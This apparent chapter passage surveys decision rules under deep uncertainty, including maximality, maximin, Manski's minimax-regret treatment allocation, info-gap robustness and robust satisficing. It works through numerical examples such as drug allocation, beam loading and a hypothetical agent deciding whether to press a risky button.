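In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness about an act's consequences. Helping a stranger across the road changes the timing of other people's days, and so affects which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants might be a tyrant, but not helping could equally well lead to one. Greaves argues that in such simple cases one may treat the unforeseeable effects as equally likely to favour either option, so they cancel out. In complex cases there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For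 instance, saving children's lives may change the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that this would do lasting good and that it would do lasting harm. These arguments are not symmetric in a way that would justify even odds, so it is natural to represent the uncertainty with a set of probabilities.

Which options an agent may choose depends on the decision rule. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) considers the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. It forbids only options that Bewley's rule ranks below another. Mogensen compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The malaria charity does far more foreseeable good per dollar, but the rule permits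 both donations because the long-run effects could favour either. Levi's more demanding rule permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set, but with just two options it will usually permit both here too.

Maximin does choose, but its choice can depend on something irrelevant. For illustration, let bed nets do 10 units of foreseeable good and a wish 1. Suppose the nets also have a long-run effect of 1,000 if population growth turns out well and −1,000 if it turns out badly, and that nothing is known about which is more likely. If the rest of the future is worth 0 in both cases, the totals are

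nets: 1,010 or −990

wish: 1 or 1

so maximin chooses the wish. Now suppose that the future in which population growth turns out badly is better by 2,000 for some unrelated reason, whatever the donor does. The totals become

nets: 1,010 or 1,010

wish: 1 or 2,001

and maximin chooses the nets. The donation makes exactly the same difference in each future as before. The maximality rule compares options within each future, so it permits both options in either version.

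An infra-Bayesian agent could assign separate laws to the good and bad effects of population growth, and the weights on those laws would then determine its choice. But the weights would come from its prior, and nobody will be able to check them in time. The permissive rules at least make this ignorance visible, though they leave the donor to choose on some other basis. They also allow someone to pass over a large and certain benefit for a small one.

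Discounting makes the problem smaller. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99 per year, an effect a thousand years from now counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its size. But the learning guarantees hold in the limit as *γ* approaches 1, so an agent patient enough to benefit from them also gives more weight than a less patient agent would to effects it will never observe.

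## Partial identification and minimax regret

Economists who advise governments also face questions that no amount of data will answer. For example, they can count how many people found work after a training course, but not how many of them would have found work without it. The economist Charles Manski and others have studied what can be learned from such data and how to choose when the data don't settle the question. Like infra-Bayesians, they are reluctant to put a single probability on what the data can't determine. But most of them reject maximin as too pessimistic and measure regret instead.

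### What unlimited data leave open

A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data of the available kind, combined with the assumptions one accepts, would only narrow it to a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) treats missing outcomes as the basic example.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to 1,000 patients and later traces 800 of them, of whom 560 have recovered. Nobody knows what happened to the other 200. The recovery rate among all the patients is

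0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (the recovery rate among the missing)

The rate among the missing outcomes could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate is between 0.56 and 0.76. The width of this range, 0.20, is the share of outcomes that are missing.

Sampling error is a separate problem. As an estimate for future patients, the figure of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.03, because it comes from only 800 people. With a million patients the margin would shrink to about 0.001, but if a fifth of them went missing, the range would still run from 0.56 to 0.76. To narrow the range, the hospital has to trace the missing patients or assume something about them.

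Researchers often assume that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others, which gives exactly 0.7. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. Patients may have stopped coming because they felt well or because they had died.

Weaker assumptions can also narrow the range of possible values. In one of Manski's examples, the data on three doctors' patients put the survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first doctor, 0.2 and 0.6 for the second, and 0.5 and 1 for the third. If we assume that the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The first doctor's range, though the narrowest, does not affect this result.

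When researchers compare treatments, they can't observe how a patient would have done on the treatment that patient didn't get. Suppose half of the patients chose treatment A and 60% of them recovered, while the other half chose B and 80% recovered. If everyone had taken A, the recovery rate would have been between 30% and 80%. If everyone had taken B, it would have been between 40% and 90%. With two treatments, the widths of these ranges always add up to 100 percentage points, and the ranges always share at least one value. So without further assumptions, the data can't establish which treatment is better.

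### A known treatment and an uncertain one

Suppose doctors know from long experience that treatment A succeeds for half of patients. Treatment B is new, and they know only that its success rate is between 0.3 and 0.8. A health agency has to decide who gets which. If it follows maximin, it compares the worst-case success rates, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and gives everyone A. If B's true rate is 0.8, this means an average of 0.3 fewer successes per patient than giving everyone B.

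Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It measures regret against the best the agency could have done if it had known B's true rate. The infra-Bayesian bounds measure regret against the maximin value instead, and by that measure an agency that gives everyone A has no regret.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, works out the solution when the agency can divide the population. Let *s* be the share of patients who get B, and *b* its true success rate. The regret per patient is

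(1 − *s*) × (*b* − 0.5) if B is better

*s* × (0.5 − *b*) if A is better

These are largest at the ends of the range, where they equal 0.3 × (1 − *s*) and 0.2 × *s*. Giving B to more patients lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal. This happens at *s* = 0.6, where both are 0.12. In general, if A has a known success rate *W* and B's rate is between *L* and *U*, with *W* somewhere between them, then

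share given B = (*U* − *W*) / (*U* − *L*)

| Allocation | Success rate if B's rate is 0.3 | Success rate if B's rate is 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 60% get B | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Everyone gets B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The split has the smallest regret, but it guarantees a success rate of only 0.38, whereas maximin guarantees 0.5. An agency that couldn't tolerate a rate below 0.5 would have good reason to stay with A.

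If the agency must give everyone the same treatment, it minimizes its maximum regret by choosing B, whose maximum regret is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for A. This amounts to comparing A's rate with the midpoint of B's range, 0.55. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would make the same choice. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a similar midpoint rule for treatments whose results come in ordered grades.

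Minimax regret favours the status quo less than maximin does because it takes B's best case into account. If that best case rose from 0.8 to 1, maximin would still give everyone A, but minimax regret would raise B's share from 60% to 71%. Manski sees no intrinsic reason to put the burden of proof on the innovation, as medical research usually does. A standard trial accepts a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, but a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better. Minimax regret weighs both mistakes in the same way, by how much worse the outcome would be. It doesn't favour new treatments either. If B's range were 0 to 0.6, only a sixth of patients would get it.

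Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, gives a more general reason to prefer minimax regret. Under maximin, the choice depends on worlds where outcomes are very bad, even if the choice makes no difference there, while under minimax regret it depends on worlds where the choice matters a great deal. In the last section's charity example, an unrelated improvement in one future changed the maximin choice from the wish to the bed nets. Minimax regret avoids this because the improvement cancels out of the regrets, which are at most 991 for the nets and 1,009 for the wish in both versions. A donor who minimizes the largest regret therefore chooses the nets either way, or gives them just over half of the money if the donation can be divided.

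### An option that nobody takes

Regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding an option can change the choice between the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret for this reason in 1954.

Suppose B's success rate is either 0.3 or 0.8, and a third treatment, C, becomes available. C succeeds for 70% of patients if B's rate is 0.3, and for nobody if B's rate is 0.8. The regrets are now

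A: 0.2 or 0.3

B: 0.4 or 0

C: 0 or 0.8

If everyone must get the same treatment, the agency now chooses A, although it would have chosen B if C weren't available. If it can divide the population, its best allocation gives A to 80% of patients and B to 20%. Adding C has cut B's share from 60% to 20%, even though no patient receives C.

One can reply that C isn't irrelevant. In a world where B's success rate is 0.3, adding C means patients could have had a 70% chance of success, so B falls further short of the best option. This reply is fair when the list of options is short and everyone agrees on it. It is less convincing for an artificial agent, whose options include every policy it could follow. The agent's choice might then depend on some strange policy it would never adopt, or on whether its designer happened to leave that policy off the list.

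Maximin ranks A and B the same way whatever else is available, but facts irrelevant to the choice can change its ranking, as the charity example showed. An agent that maximizes expected value under a single probability distribution avoids both this problem and minimax regret's dependence on the other available options. Kosoy's search for decision rules that allow learning doesn't decide between maximin and minimax regret, because it covers only rules that score each policy by its own results, which minimax regret doesn't do.

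### Decisions that can't be divided

Manski illustrates the case for splitting with an imaginary disease called x-pox, which has infected everyone in a community and kills anyone who isn't treated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

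A single patient can't take half of each treatment, but can toss a coin to choose one. Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, shows that a lottery and a fractional split lead to the same minimax-regret problem. In practice they differ, because if the agency gives everyone B with a probability of 60%, its regret after the lottery may be 0.2 or 0.3 per patient. The figure of 0.12 is an average over the lottery's possible results, so it supports using a lottery only if Murphy has to fix B's success rate before seeing the result, as in the earlier coin examples.

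Splitting also treats people in the same situation differently. Manski replies that they all have the same chance beforehand, and that society already accepts this kind of equality in random tax audits, calls for jury service and the Vietnam War draft lottery. But he acknowledges that a society may reasonably insist on more than equal chances.

*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) also makes an exception for large fixed costs. In the example with A and B, suppose the fixed cost of providing both treatments is equivalent to losing 0.08 successes per patient. The split's largest regret is then 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2, which is no better than giving everyone B.

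Some decisions affect everyone at once, so the only way to split them is by lottery. Governments could set different emissions rules for different firms, but as Manski points out, the firms all share one atmosphere, so the effects of a mistaken rule wouldn't be limited to the firms that follow it.

### Splitting as an experiment

When the agency can divide the population, the patients who get B also show how well it works. Manski therefore proposes reapplying the formula to each new group, using what has been learned from earlier groups.

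In Manski's example, a school district considers adding a summer course before high school. Without the course, students complete an average of 2.7 of the next four grades. At first the district knows only that the average with the course is between 0 and 4, so it enrols (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5% of students. A year later, 90% of them have completed their first grade, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9, and the district enrols 40% of the next group. The share then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the average with the course turns out to be 3.1. A district using maximin would have enrolled no one, because the worst case with the course was 0, and so would have learned nothing about its effect.

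One objection is that an experiment could have resolved the ambiguity, so this success doesn't show that minimax regret is right for ambiguity that will last. An infra-Bayesian agent might also have tried the course if one of its laws had implied good results. It would have risked little by starting with a few students, just as the agent with two arms could turn back after a small loss.

The objection is correct about the school district, but the formula doesn't depend on learning. If everyone with x-pox needs treatment today, the formula still gives each treatment to half of them. Regret is then the only reason to split them, which makes the case for splitting weaker, as Manski's even-handedness about x-pox suggests.

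The maximin district would stay ignorant for the same reason as the agent that never presses a harmless button. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski warns that a society that defers to the status quo may never find out what an innovation is worth. The hospital, by contrast, can never learn about the patients it cannot trace, whatever it does.

### Choosing from a sample

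So far, we have assumed that the agency knows the exact limits of B's success rate. In practice it has to estimate them from a sample, which adds sampling error to partial identification. Economists then usually minimize the largest *expected* regret, averaging over the samples the agency might have drawn. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, stresses that this guarantee applies to the procedure, not to the recommendation that a particular sample produces.

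In 2007 Manski studied trials that represent only part of the population, for instance because only volunteers take part. Let *p* be the share of the population that the trial represents, and *d* the amount by which B's success rate exceeds A's in that part. As Stoye restates the result, if *d* is known exactly, then minimax regret gives B to a share

½ + *p* × *d* / (2 × (1 − *p*))

of patients, or to nobody or everyone if this is below 0 or above 1. With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, the share is 70%. With *d* = 0.25 or more, everyone gets B, because its lead in the trial is then large enough to make up for the worst possible results among the rest.

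Stoye (2007) adds sampling error and finds that, beyond a certain sample size, more data no longer reduce the largest regret, which stays at (1 − *p*)/2, where *p* is the share of the population the trial represents. That sample size is 25 patients if the trial represents 80% of the population and about 15,400 if it represents 99%. In the worst world, the two treatments do equally well in the trial, but outside it one always succeeds and the other always fails, so a trial of any size can't reveal which is better. More patients would still help in other worlds, but minimax regret depends only on the worst one.

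Minimax regret can also be too pessimistic. Stoye shows that if the agency doesn't know *p* and can't rule out that it is 0, ignoring the trial and tossing a coin achieves minimax regret.

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, considers trials whose results may not carry over. Suppose a foreign trial estimates how much a new treatment raises the recovery rate, and the effect at home may differ from the effect abroad by up to *k* in either direction. Let *σ* be the standard error of the estimate. If

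*k* ≤ √(π/2) × *σ*

then the best rule is to adopt the treatment whenever the estimate is positive. If *k* is larger than this, the agency should randomize. With *k* equal to 10 percentage points, it follows the sign of the estimate if *σ* is at least about 8 points, and randomizes if the trial is more precise.

A better trial leads to more hedging. Suppose *σ* is only 1 point and the agency follows the sign of the estimate. If the effect is −1.6 points abroad and +8.4 at home, the agency will almost certainly reject a good treatment, and its expected regret is about 7.9 points. By randomizing, it can keep its largest expected regret down to 5 points. In a small trial, sampling error already makes the sign hard to predict, so the agency doesn't need to randomize as well.

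Yata extends this result to several studies and much more complicated unknowns, assuming normally distributed errors and a convex, symmetric set of possibilities. Yata applies it to a programme in Burkina Faso that ranked 293 villages by score and built schools in 132 of them, asking whether the programme should also build in the top fifth of the remaining villages. No data directly showed the effect of a school there, so Yata assumed that enrolment changes only gradually with a village's score. For plausible rates of change, the minimax-regret choice was not to build.

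Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that infinitely many rules share the smallest possible maximum regret when the range is wide enough compared with the sampling error. Suppose *k* is 10 points and *σ* is 5. Under one optimal rule, the share of patients treated rises with the estimate along a smooth S-shaped curve that never reaches 0% or 100%. Under another, the share rises in a straight line from 0% at an estimate of −9.4 points to 100% at +9.4. At an estimate of +4, the first rule treats 74% of patients and the second treats 71%. At +10, the first treats 95% and the second treats everyone. Any weighted average of the two rules is also optimal.

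Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that, in these cases, every optimal rule that responds in the natural direction to the best weighted sum of the data must randomize for some results. They recommend the straight-line rule because it randomizes over the narrowest range. In this example, the rule approaches Manski's formula as the sampling error disappears.

The same paper has results on two alternatives to minimax regret. Under broad conditions, an agency that uses maximin keeps the status quo whatever the trial finds. Ruling out rules that are worse in every respect doesn't help either, because under partial identification there are none. Even a rule that adopts the treatment only when the trial goes badly does better than its rivals in some possible world. The agency therefore has to choose a criterion on grounds other than the data.

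A common complaint about minimax regret is that its worst cases are implausible. Opocher suggests that one could recalculate the worst case after seeing the data, which would combine minimax with Bayesian thinking. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) take a related approach in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*. They learn what they can from the data and minimize the largest regret only over what remains unknown.

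Standard large-sample theory also loses the balance between sampling error and the unidentified range, because the error shrinks to zero while the range stays as wide as before. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proposes a framework in which both shrink together, and applies it to problems such as combining the results of several experiments.

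### What a regret-minimizing agent does with the button

In the button problem, a day is worth 0.5 at work and either 1 or 0 after pressing, so Manski's formula gives a probability of pressing of (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0) = 0.5. This is the coin toss from the discussion of traps, which limits the maximum regret to 0.25 per day. A maximin agent, which never presses, risks a regret of 0.5 per day. But if the world is bad, an agent that tosses the coin has a 50% chance of ruining the rest of its life.

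The agent also has to keep to its plan. If the coin lands tails and the agent reconsiders the next morning, it will toss again for the same reason as before, because it has learned nothing about the button. After ten mornings, the chance that it still hasn't pressed is less than one in a thousand. If it planned to press halfway through its life and reconsidered every morning, it would keep moving the date to halfway through its remaining time, and would hardly ever press. Stoye notes that minimax regret shares this weakness with maximin when agents update in the most obvious way, so a regret-minimizing agent would also need to choose its whole policy at the start.

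Applying the formula to many agents one group at a time can be reckless. Suppose 1,000 robots in the same world each have their own button. Under the formula, 500 of them would press on the first day, although a single press would show the others what happens.

Minimax regret treats permanent ruin the same as a permanently missed opportunity of equal size. A designer who thinks ruin is worse can give it a lower value, but this lowers the agent's probability of pressing without ever making it zero. If a day after a bad press is worth −99.5 instead of 0, the agent still presses with probability 0.5/100.5, or about half a percent. If it decides separately on each of 200 such buttons, it has about a 63% chance of pressing at least one, whereas a maximin agent would press none.

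## Info-gap robustness and robust satisficing

Maximin and minimax-regret agents choose based on the extremes of what they consider possible. Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, instead starts from a best estimate and a required outcome. For each option, the agent works out how wrong the estimate could be while the option still achieves the required outcome, then chooses the option that tolerates the largest error.

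### How wrong the estimate can be

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces the method with the example of a beam. An engineer has an estimate of the load on the beam, but the true load may differ from it at any point by an unknown amount. The engineer therefore considers a family of sets *U*(*h*), each containing every pattern of load that stays within *h* of the estimate along the entire beam. *U*(0) contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. The family has no largest member, because the engineer doesn't claim to know the greatest possible error.

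The beam fails if its bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends it, exceeds a critical value *M*. For a beam of length *L*, supported at both ends, with the same estimated load *e* on every metre, the largest error at which it can't fail is

robustness = 8*M*/*L*² − *e*

Suppose the beam is 4 metres long, the estimated load is 1,000 newtons per metre and the critical value is 4,000 newton-metres. The robustness is then 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 newtons per metre, so the beam holds even if the load is twice the estimate everywhere.

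In general, let *R*(*q*, *u*) be the reward from decision *q* when the unknown quantity is *u*, and let *r* be the required reward. Then

robustness of *q* = the largest *h* such that *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* in *U*(*h*)

If *q* misses the requirement even when the estimate is correct, its robustness is 0. Ben-Haim also defines a measure for good surprises, using a windfall reward *w* that is much higher than *r*:

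opportuneness of *q* = the smallest *h* such that *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *w* for some *u* in *U*(*h*)

A low figure is better here, because it means that a small error is enough to make the windfall possible.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two projects, and *u* is the amount by which some cost exceeds its estimate. Project A yields 5 − *u* and project B yields 8 − 3*u*. If *u* is between −*h* and *h*, their worst yields are 5 − *h* and 8 − 3*h*. Setting each equal to the requirement *r* and solving for *h* gives a robustness of 5 − *r* for A and (8 − *r*)/3 for B.

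| Required yield | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Equal |
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 | B |
| 6 | 0 | 0.67 | B |

The ranking switches at 3.5 because B has the better estimate but is more sensitive to error. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, proves that in a class of linear models rankings switch only under this condition. The more an agent demands, the less error it can tolerate, and an agent that demands B's full estimated yield of 8 can tolerate none.

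B gives a windfall of 11 only if the cost is 1 below its estimate, and A only if it is 6 below. B therefore has better opportuneness, while A is more robust if the requirement is 2. An agent that cares about both robustness and opportuneness has to decide which matters more.

### The same choice as maximin

A maximin agent that allows for errors up to a fixed size *h* compares 5 − *h* with 8 − 3*h*. It chooses B if *h* is below 1.5 and A if it is above 1.5. An agent that requires 4 therefore chooses like a maximin agent with *h* = 1.33, and an agent that requires 2 chooses like one with *h* = 3.

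Such a match exists whenever worst-case rewards fall steadily as the error grows. If *h* equals the robustness of the most robust option, that option's worst case is exactly *r* and every less robust option's worst case is below *r*, so a maximin agent also chooses the most robust option.

Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, goes further, arguing in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that the robustness model is itself a simple instance of maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced around 1940. To see why, suppose the agent chooses both a decision *q* and an error size *h*. Murphy then picks any *u* in *U*(*h*), and the agent scores *h* if *q* still meets the requirement under *u* and 0 otherwise. The highest score the agent can guarantee is the robustness of the most robust decision. Conversely, according to *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in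 Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023), one can rewrite classical worst-case problems as a search for the largest set of possibilities that still allows a given target to be met.

Ben-Haim accepts that maximin and robust satisficing sometimes lead to the same decision, but sees important differences. A maximin agent has to know the greatest possible error, which is a fact about the world and often what people know least about. A robust-satisficing agent only has to calculate how much error its own choice can tolerate. The two agents can also choose differently when they have the same information. If the error is known to be at most 2, a maximin agent chooses A, whose worst yield is 3 compared with 2 for B. An agent that needs 4 chooses B and accepts the lower worst case, because A would miss the requirement at any error above 1.

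In *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, Sniedovich dismisses Ben-Haim's contrast between the methods as a diversion from the simple question of how the two formulas relate. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. But in the translation the agent's score is the error it can tolerate, not the yield, so a stated requirement and a stated worst case are still different inputs. The equivalence does mean that the agent is still reasoning about a worst case. An agent that requires only 2 acts as if errors as large as 3 were possible.

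Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is sometimes more likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. If the requirement is 4, A succeeds when *u* is at most 1 and B succeeds when *u* is at most 1.33. B succeeds whenever A does, so B is at least as likely to succeed under every distribution. Ben-Haim proves this for problems with one unknown number, where the outcome moves in only one direction as that number rises.

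With several unknowns, the result holds only if the sets measure errors on the right scale. Suppose A depends on the price of steel and B on the price of copper, and copper prices vary ten times as much. B could then tolerate a slightly larger error and still be far more likely to fail. Ben-Haim points out that an agent can learn the right scale without learning the full distribution, and that success reinforces this learning. But an agent that chooses only once, or never sees the consequences, can't learn the scale from its own results.

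### Searching near a doubtful estimate

Sniedovich's other criticism is that info-gap robustness is local, because it measures only the unbroken region around the estimate in which an option succeeds. Suppose the estimate is 0 but the true value could be anywhere from −100 to 100. Option C meets the requirement only between −2 and 2, while option D meets it everywhere except between 1.5 and 1.6. C's robustness is 2 and D's is about 1.5, so an info-gap agent chooses C, although D succeeds almost everywhere. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) therefore rejects the claim that the theory finds the decision with the widest range of satisfactory outcomes.

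This matters most under severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be very poor. If the true value is 60, C's ability to tolerate an error of 2 doesn't help. According to Ben-Haim's lecture notes, the method's validity depends on whether the nested sets contain a realistic description of the system at some *h*. Here *U*(60) contains the true value, but C fails long before *h* reaches 60.

Hayes, Barry and colleagues also criticise info-gap theory in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013). In passages that Sniedovich quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), they object that its users bring in plausibility "in an ad hoc manner", which contradicts the theory's core premise. For example, an analyst who calls a robustness of 2 reassuring must have some idea how plausible a larger error is, while claiming not to know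 how large errors can be. Hayes and colleagues ask future users to argue for the method in each case, instead of simply claiming that it handles severe and unbounded uncertainty.

That seems a fair standard. The engineer with the beam can meet it, because measurements of similar structures show roughly how far loads stray from their estimates. An agent facing an unprecedented technology usually has no comparable measurements, so it can't meet the standard.

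### Robust satisficing as a norm

To satisfice is to seek an outcome that is good enough. Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s as advice for people who lack the time and mental capacity to find the best option. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that even someone with unlimited capacity should satisfice when the information needed to calculate probabilities doesn't exist. They propose robust satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of conditions.

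Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student who wants to study field biology and has to choose between Brown, with three relevant biologists, and Swarthmore, with one. If one biologist leaves Brown, the student can still study the subject there. They conclude that Brown is more robust, and that the student doesn't need to estimate anyone's probability of leaving. Similarly, someone who needs $1 million for retirement can look for the investment strategy that provides it under the widest range of conditions.

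They call minimax "a kind of cousin" of robust satisficing. They say that minimax is unhelpful when nobody can specify the worst outcome, and that it aims for a tolerable result in the worst case, whereas robust satisficing aims for a good enough result across many cases.

But the student's comparison may still depend on probabilities. If Brown's three biologists are close friends who are likely to leave together, the larger number offers little protection.

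In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) develop this kind of worry in detail. They set info-gap theory aside and examine Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation. Its users simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in a wide range of them. In one study, researchers simulated futures under 1,611 sets of assumptions to compare taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two as ways of cutting greenhouse gases.

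Considering the whole range avoids Sniedovich's objection about locality, since option D would now beat option C. But the agent must then measure how much of the range each option covers, and this measure may in effect be a probability. In the rain ticket example, giving equal weight to every probability in the interval produces a single probability, which the agent was supposed not to have.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer, which is that no single distribution in the set is correct if the evidence supports only the set as a whole. Measuring how much of the set an option covers would then not give the probability that the correct distribution lies in that part. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they find the objection harder to avoid when analysts count possible futures, because exactly one future will happen.

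They still see an intuitive case for robustness over maximin, which they think gives extreme distributions too much influence. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well in textbook markets and about equally badly when markets fail completely, but the first does much better in between. If the second does even slightly better in the worst case, a maximin agent chooses it.

This supports robustness but not satisficing. An agent could instead choose whichever option is best under the largest share of distributions, a rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to voting systems. Under Starr's rule, an option gets a vote from each distribution on which it is the best option, whereas under robust satisficing it gets a vote from each distribution on which it is acceptable.

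Suppose 60% of the votes favour a combined tax and subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If someone splits it into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each may get 30%, and under Starr's rule the tax wins. With approval voting, most supporters of one version would probably approve of the other too, so splitting the policy makes little difference. This is an advantage when the division of policies into options is arbitrary.

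The advantage depends on a fixed standard of what is acceptable. Robust Decision Making usually defines an acceptable result as one with low regret, so adding a new option can change which of the old ones count as acceptable. Chernoff made a similar complaint about minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold, and add that an outcome can be catastrophic even if nothing better was possible. But they acknowledge that some other voting system, without any threshold, might be better, so their case for satisficing is incomplete.

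### A target in place of a worst case

In *Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) turn the idea into an optimization method. The decision-maker has data from the past and sets an acceptable target, usually a little worse than the best result those data seem to promise. With costs instead of rewards, a target *τ* and the distribution *P̂* observed in the data, the basic model chooses the decision with the smallest *k* such that, for every distribution *P*,

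expected cost under *P* ≤ *τ* + *k* × (the distance from *P* to *P̂*)

The decision must meet the target if the future resembles the data. Otherwise it may miss the target, but by no more than an amount proportional to how different the future is. The number *k* measures the decision's fragility. *Statistical properties of robust satisficing* contrasts this with the usual worst-case approach, in which the analyst has to choose a radius around the data. That radius is a distance between distributions, which is hard to interpret in practical terms, whereas a cost target is in familiar units.

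This method can rank the two projects differently from info-gap robustness. Suppose the requirement is 4. At an error *u* above 1.33, A falls short by *u* − 1 and B by 3*u* − 4. As *u* grows, the shortfall per unit of error approaches 1 for A and 3 for B, so their fragilities are 1 and 3. The method therefore selects A, although B is more robust in Ben-Haim's sense. It selects A for any requirement up to 5, and B for requirements between 5 and 8, which A can't meet even if the estimate is correct. Because the model sets no outer limit on error, very large errors determine the choice whenever both projects would meet the requirement if the estimate were correct. In this example, the method is more cautious than info-gap for requirements between 3.5 and 5.

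Long, Sim and Zhou tested their method on choosing investment portfolios and on setting stock levels across a network of sites. They found that its solutions performed better on new data by several measures, and reduced the usual disappointment when an option that looked best on past data is put to use. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Long and Lu, 2026) applies the approach to a seller who knows only roughly how much buyers value a product. The seller sets a revenue target and minimizes the worst-case shortfall. A related method in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) limits how badly the actual result, rather than the expected one, can miss the target.

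The theory is less settled. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes robust satisficing as a way to avoid the excessive conservatism of minimax, but finds a weakness in its first statistical guarantee. Accepting a looser target is meant to increase robustness, but it weakens the guarantee without any provable gain in robustness.

### Learning to do well enough

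Researchers have also built robust satisficing into agents that learn. In *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023), the agent receives a reference distribution over its circumstances in each round, estimates rewards optimistically and takes the action with the lowest estimated fragility. Like Kosoy's extension of UCB, this combines optimism about what the agent can learn with caution about what may vary. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers an adversary that alters the agent's chosen action. The paper proves regret bounds for two algorithms under certain assumptions and tests the algorithms on problems including simulated diabetes management.

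Other work uses a threshold without requiring robustness. Satisficing regret, as in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026), measures only how far rewards fall below the threshold, so an agent that always meets it has no regret, even if it could do much better.

This modest standard allows much faster learning. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) describes an algorithm that Michel and colleagues published in 2022. The agent first pulls every arm once. Then, whenever at least one arm's average reward meets the threshold, the agent pulls the arm with the highest average. Otherwise it picks an arm at random. If some arm's expected reward is above the threshold, the total satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however many pulls the agent makes.

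Suppose arm 1 pays with probability 0.7, arm 2 pays with probability 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit is

0.1 × (1 + 1/0.1² + 1/0.2²) = 12.6

where 0.1 is the amount by which arm 2 misses the threshold and 0.2 is the amount by which arm 1 exceeds it. The same paper proves a similar limit for rewards that change over time, but only under extra assumptions, including that some arm meets the threshold throughout.

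If the threshold is 0.35, both arms are acceptable. If arm 1 gives a reward of 0 on its first pull and arm 2 gives 1, the agent may stay with arm 2 forever and lose an average of 0.3 per round, but its satisficing regret would still be zero. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points out that satisficing is the same as optimizing when only the best arm can meet the threshold. The threshold therefore strongly affects how much the agent learns. The algorithm is also unsuitable for an agent that might meet a trap, because it begins by trying every arm once.

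### Where the pessimism goes

Info-gap theory needs a best estimate, and the button problem doesn't provide one, so we have to add it. Let *p* be the probability that the world is good, and suppose the agent has an estimate of *p* but doesn't know how wrong it is. Working is worth 0.5 a day, and pressing the button on the first day has an expected value of *p* a day.

If the agent requires 0.5 a day, working meets the requirement whatever *p* is, so no other option can be more robust. Pressing immediately tolerates only a limited error in the estimate of *p*. An agent that estimates *p* at 0.99 therefore keeps working, although a maximin agent that allowed for an error of 0.05 would press. Further working days don't change the estimate or the requirement, so the agent never presses.

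If the agent requires 0.6 instead, working can't satisfy it. With an estimate of 0.7, it presses the button, accepting an estimated 30% chance of permanent ruin. A designer can therefore make the agent timid or reckless by changing the requirement slightly, without changing its beliefs.

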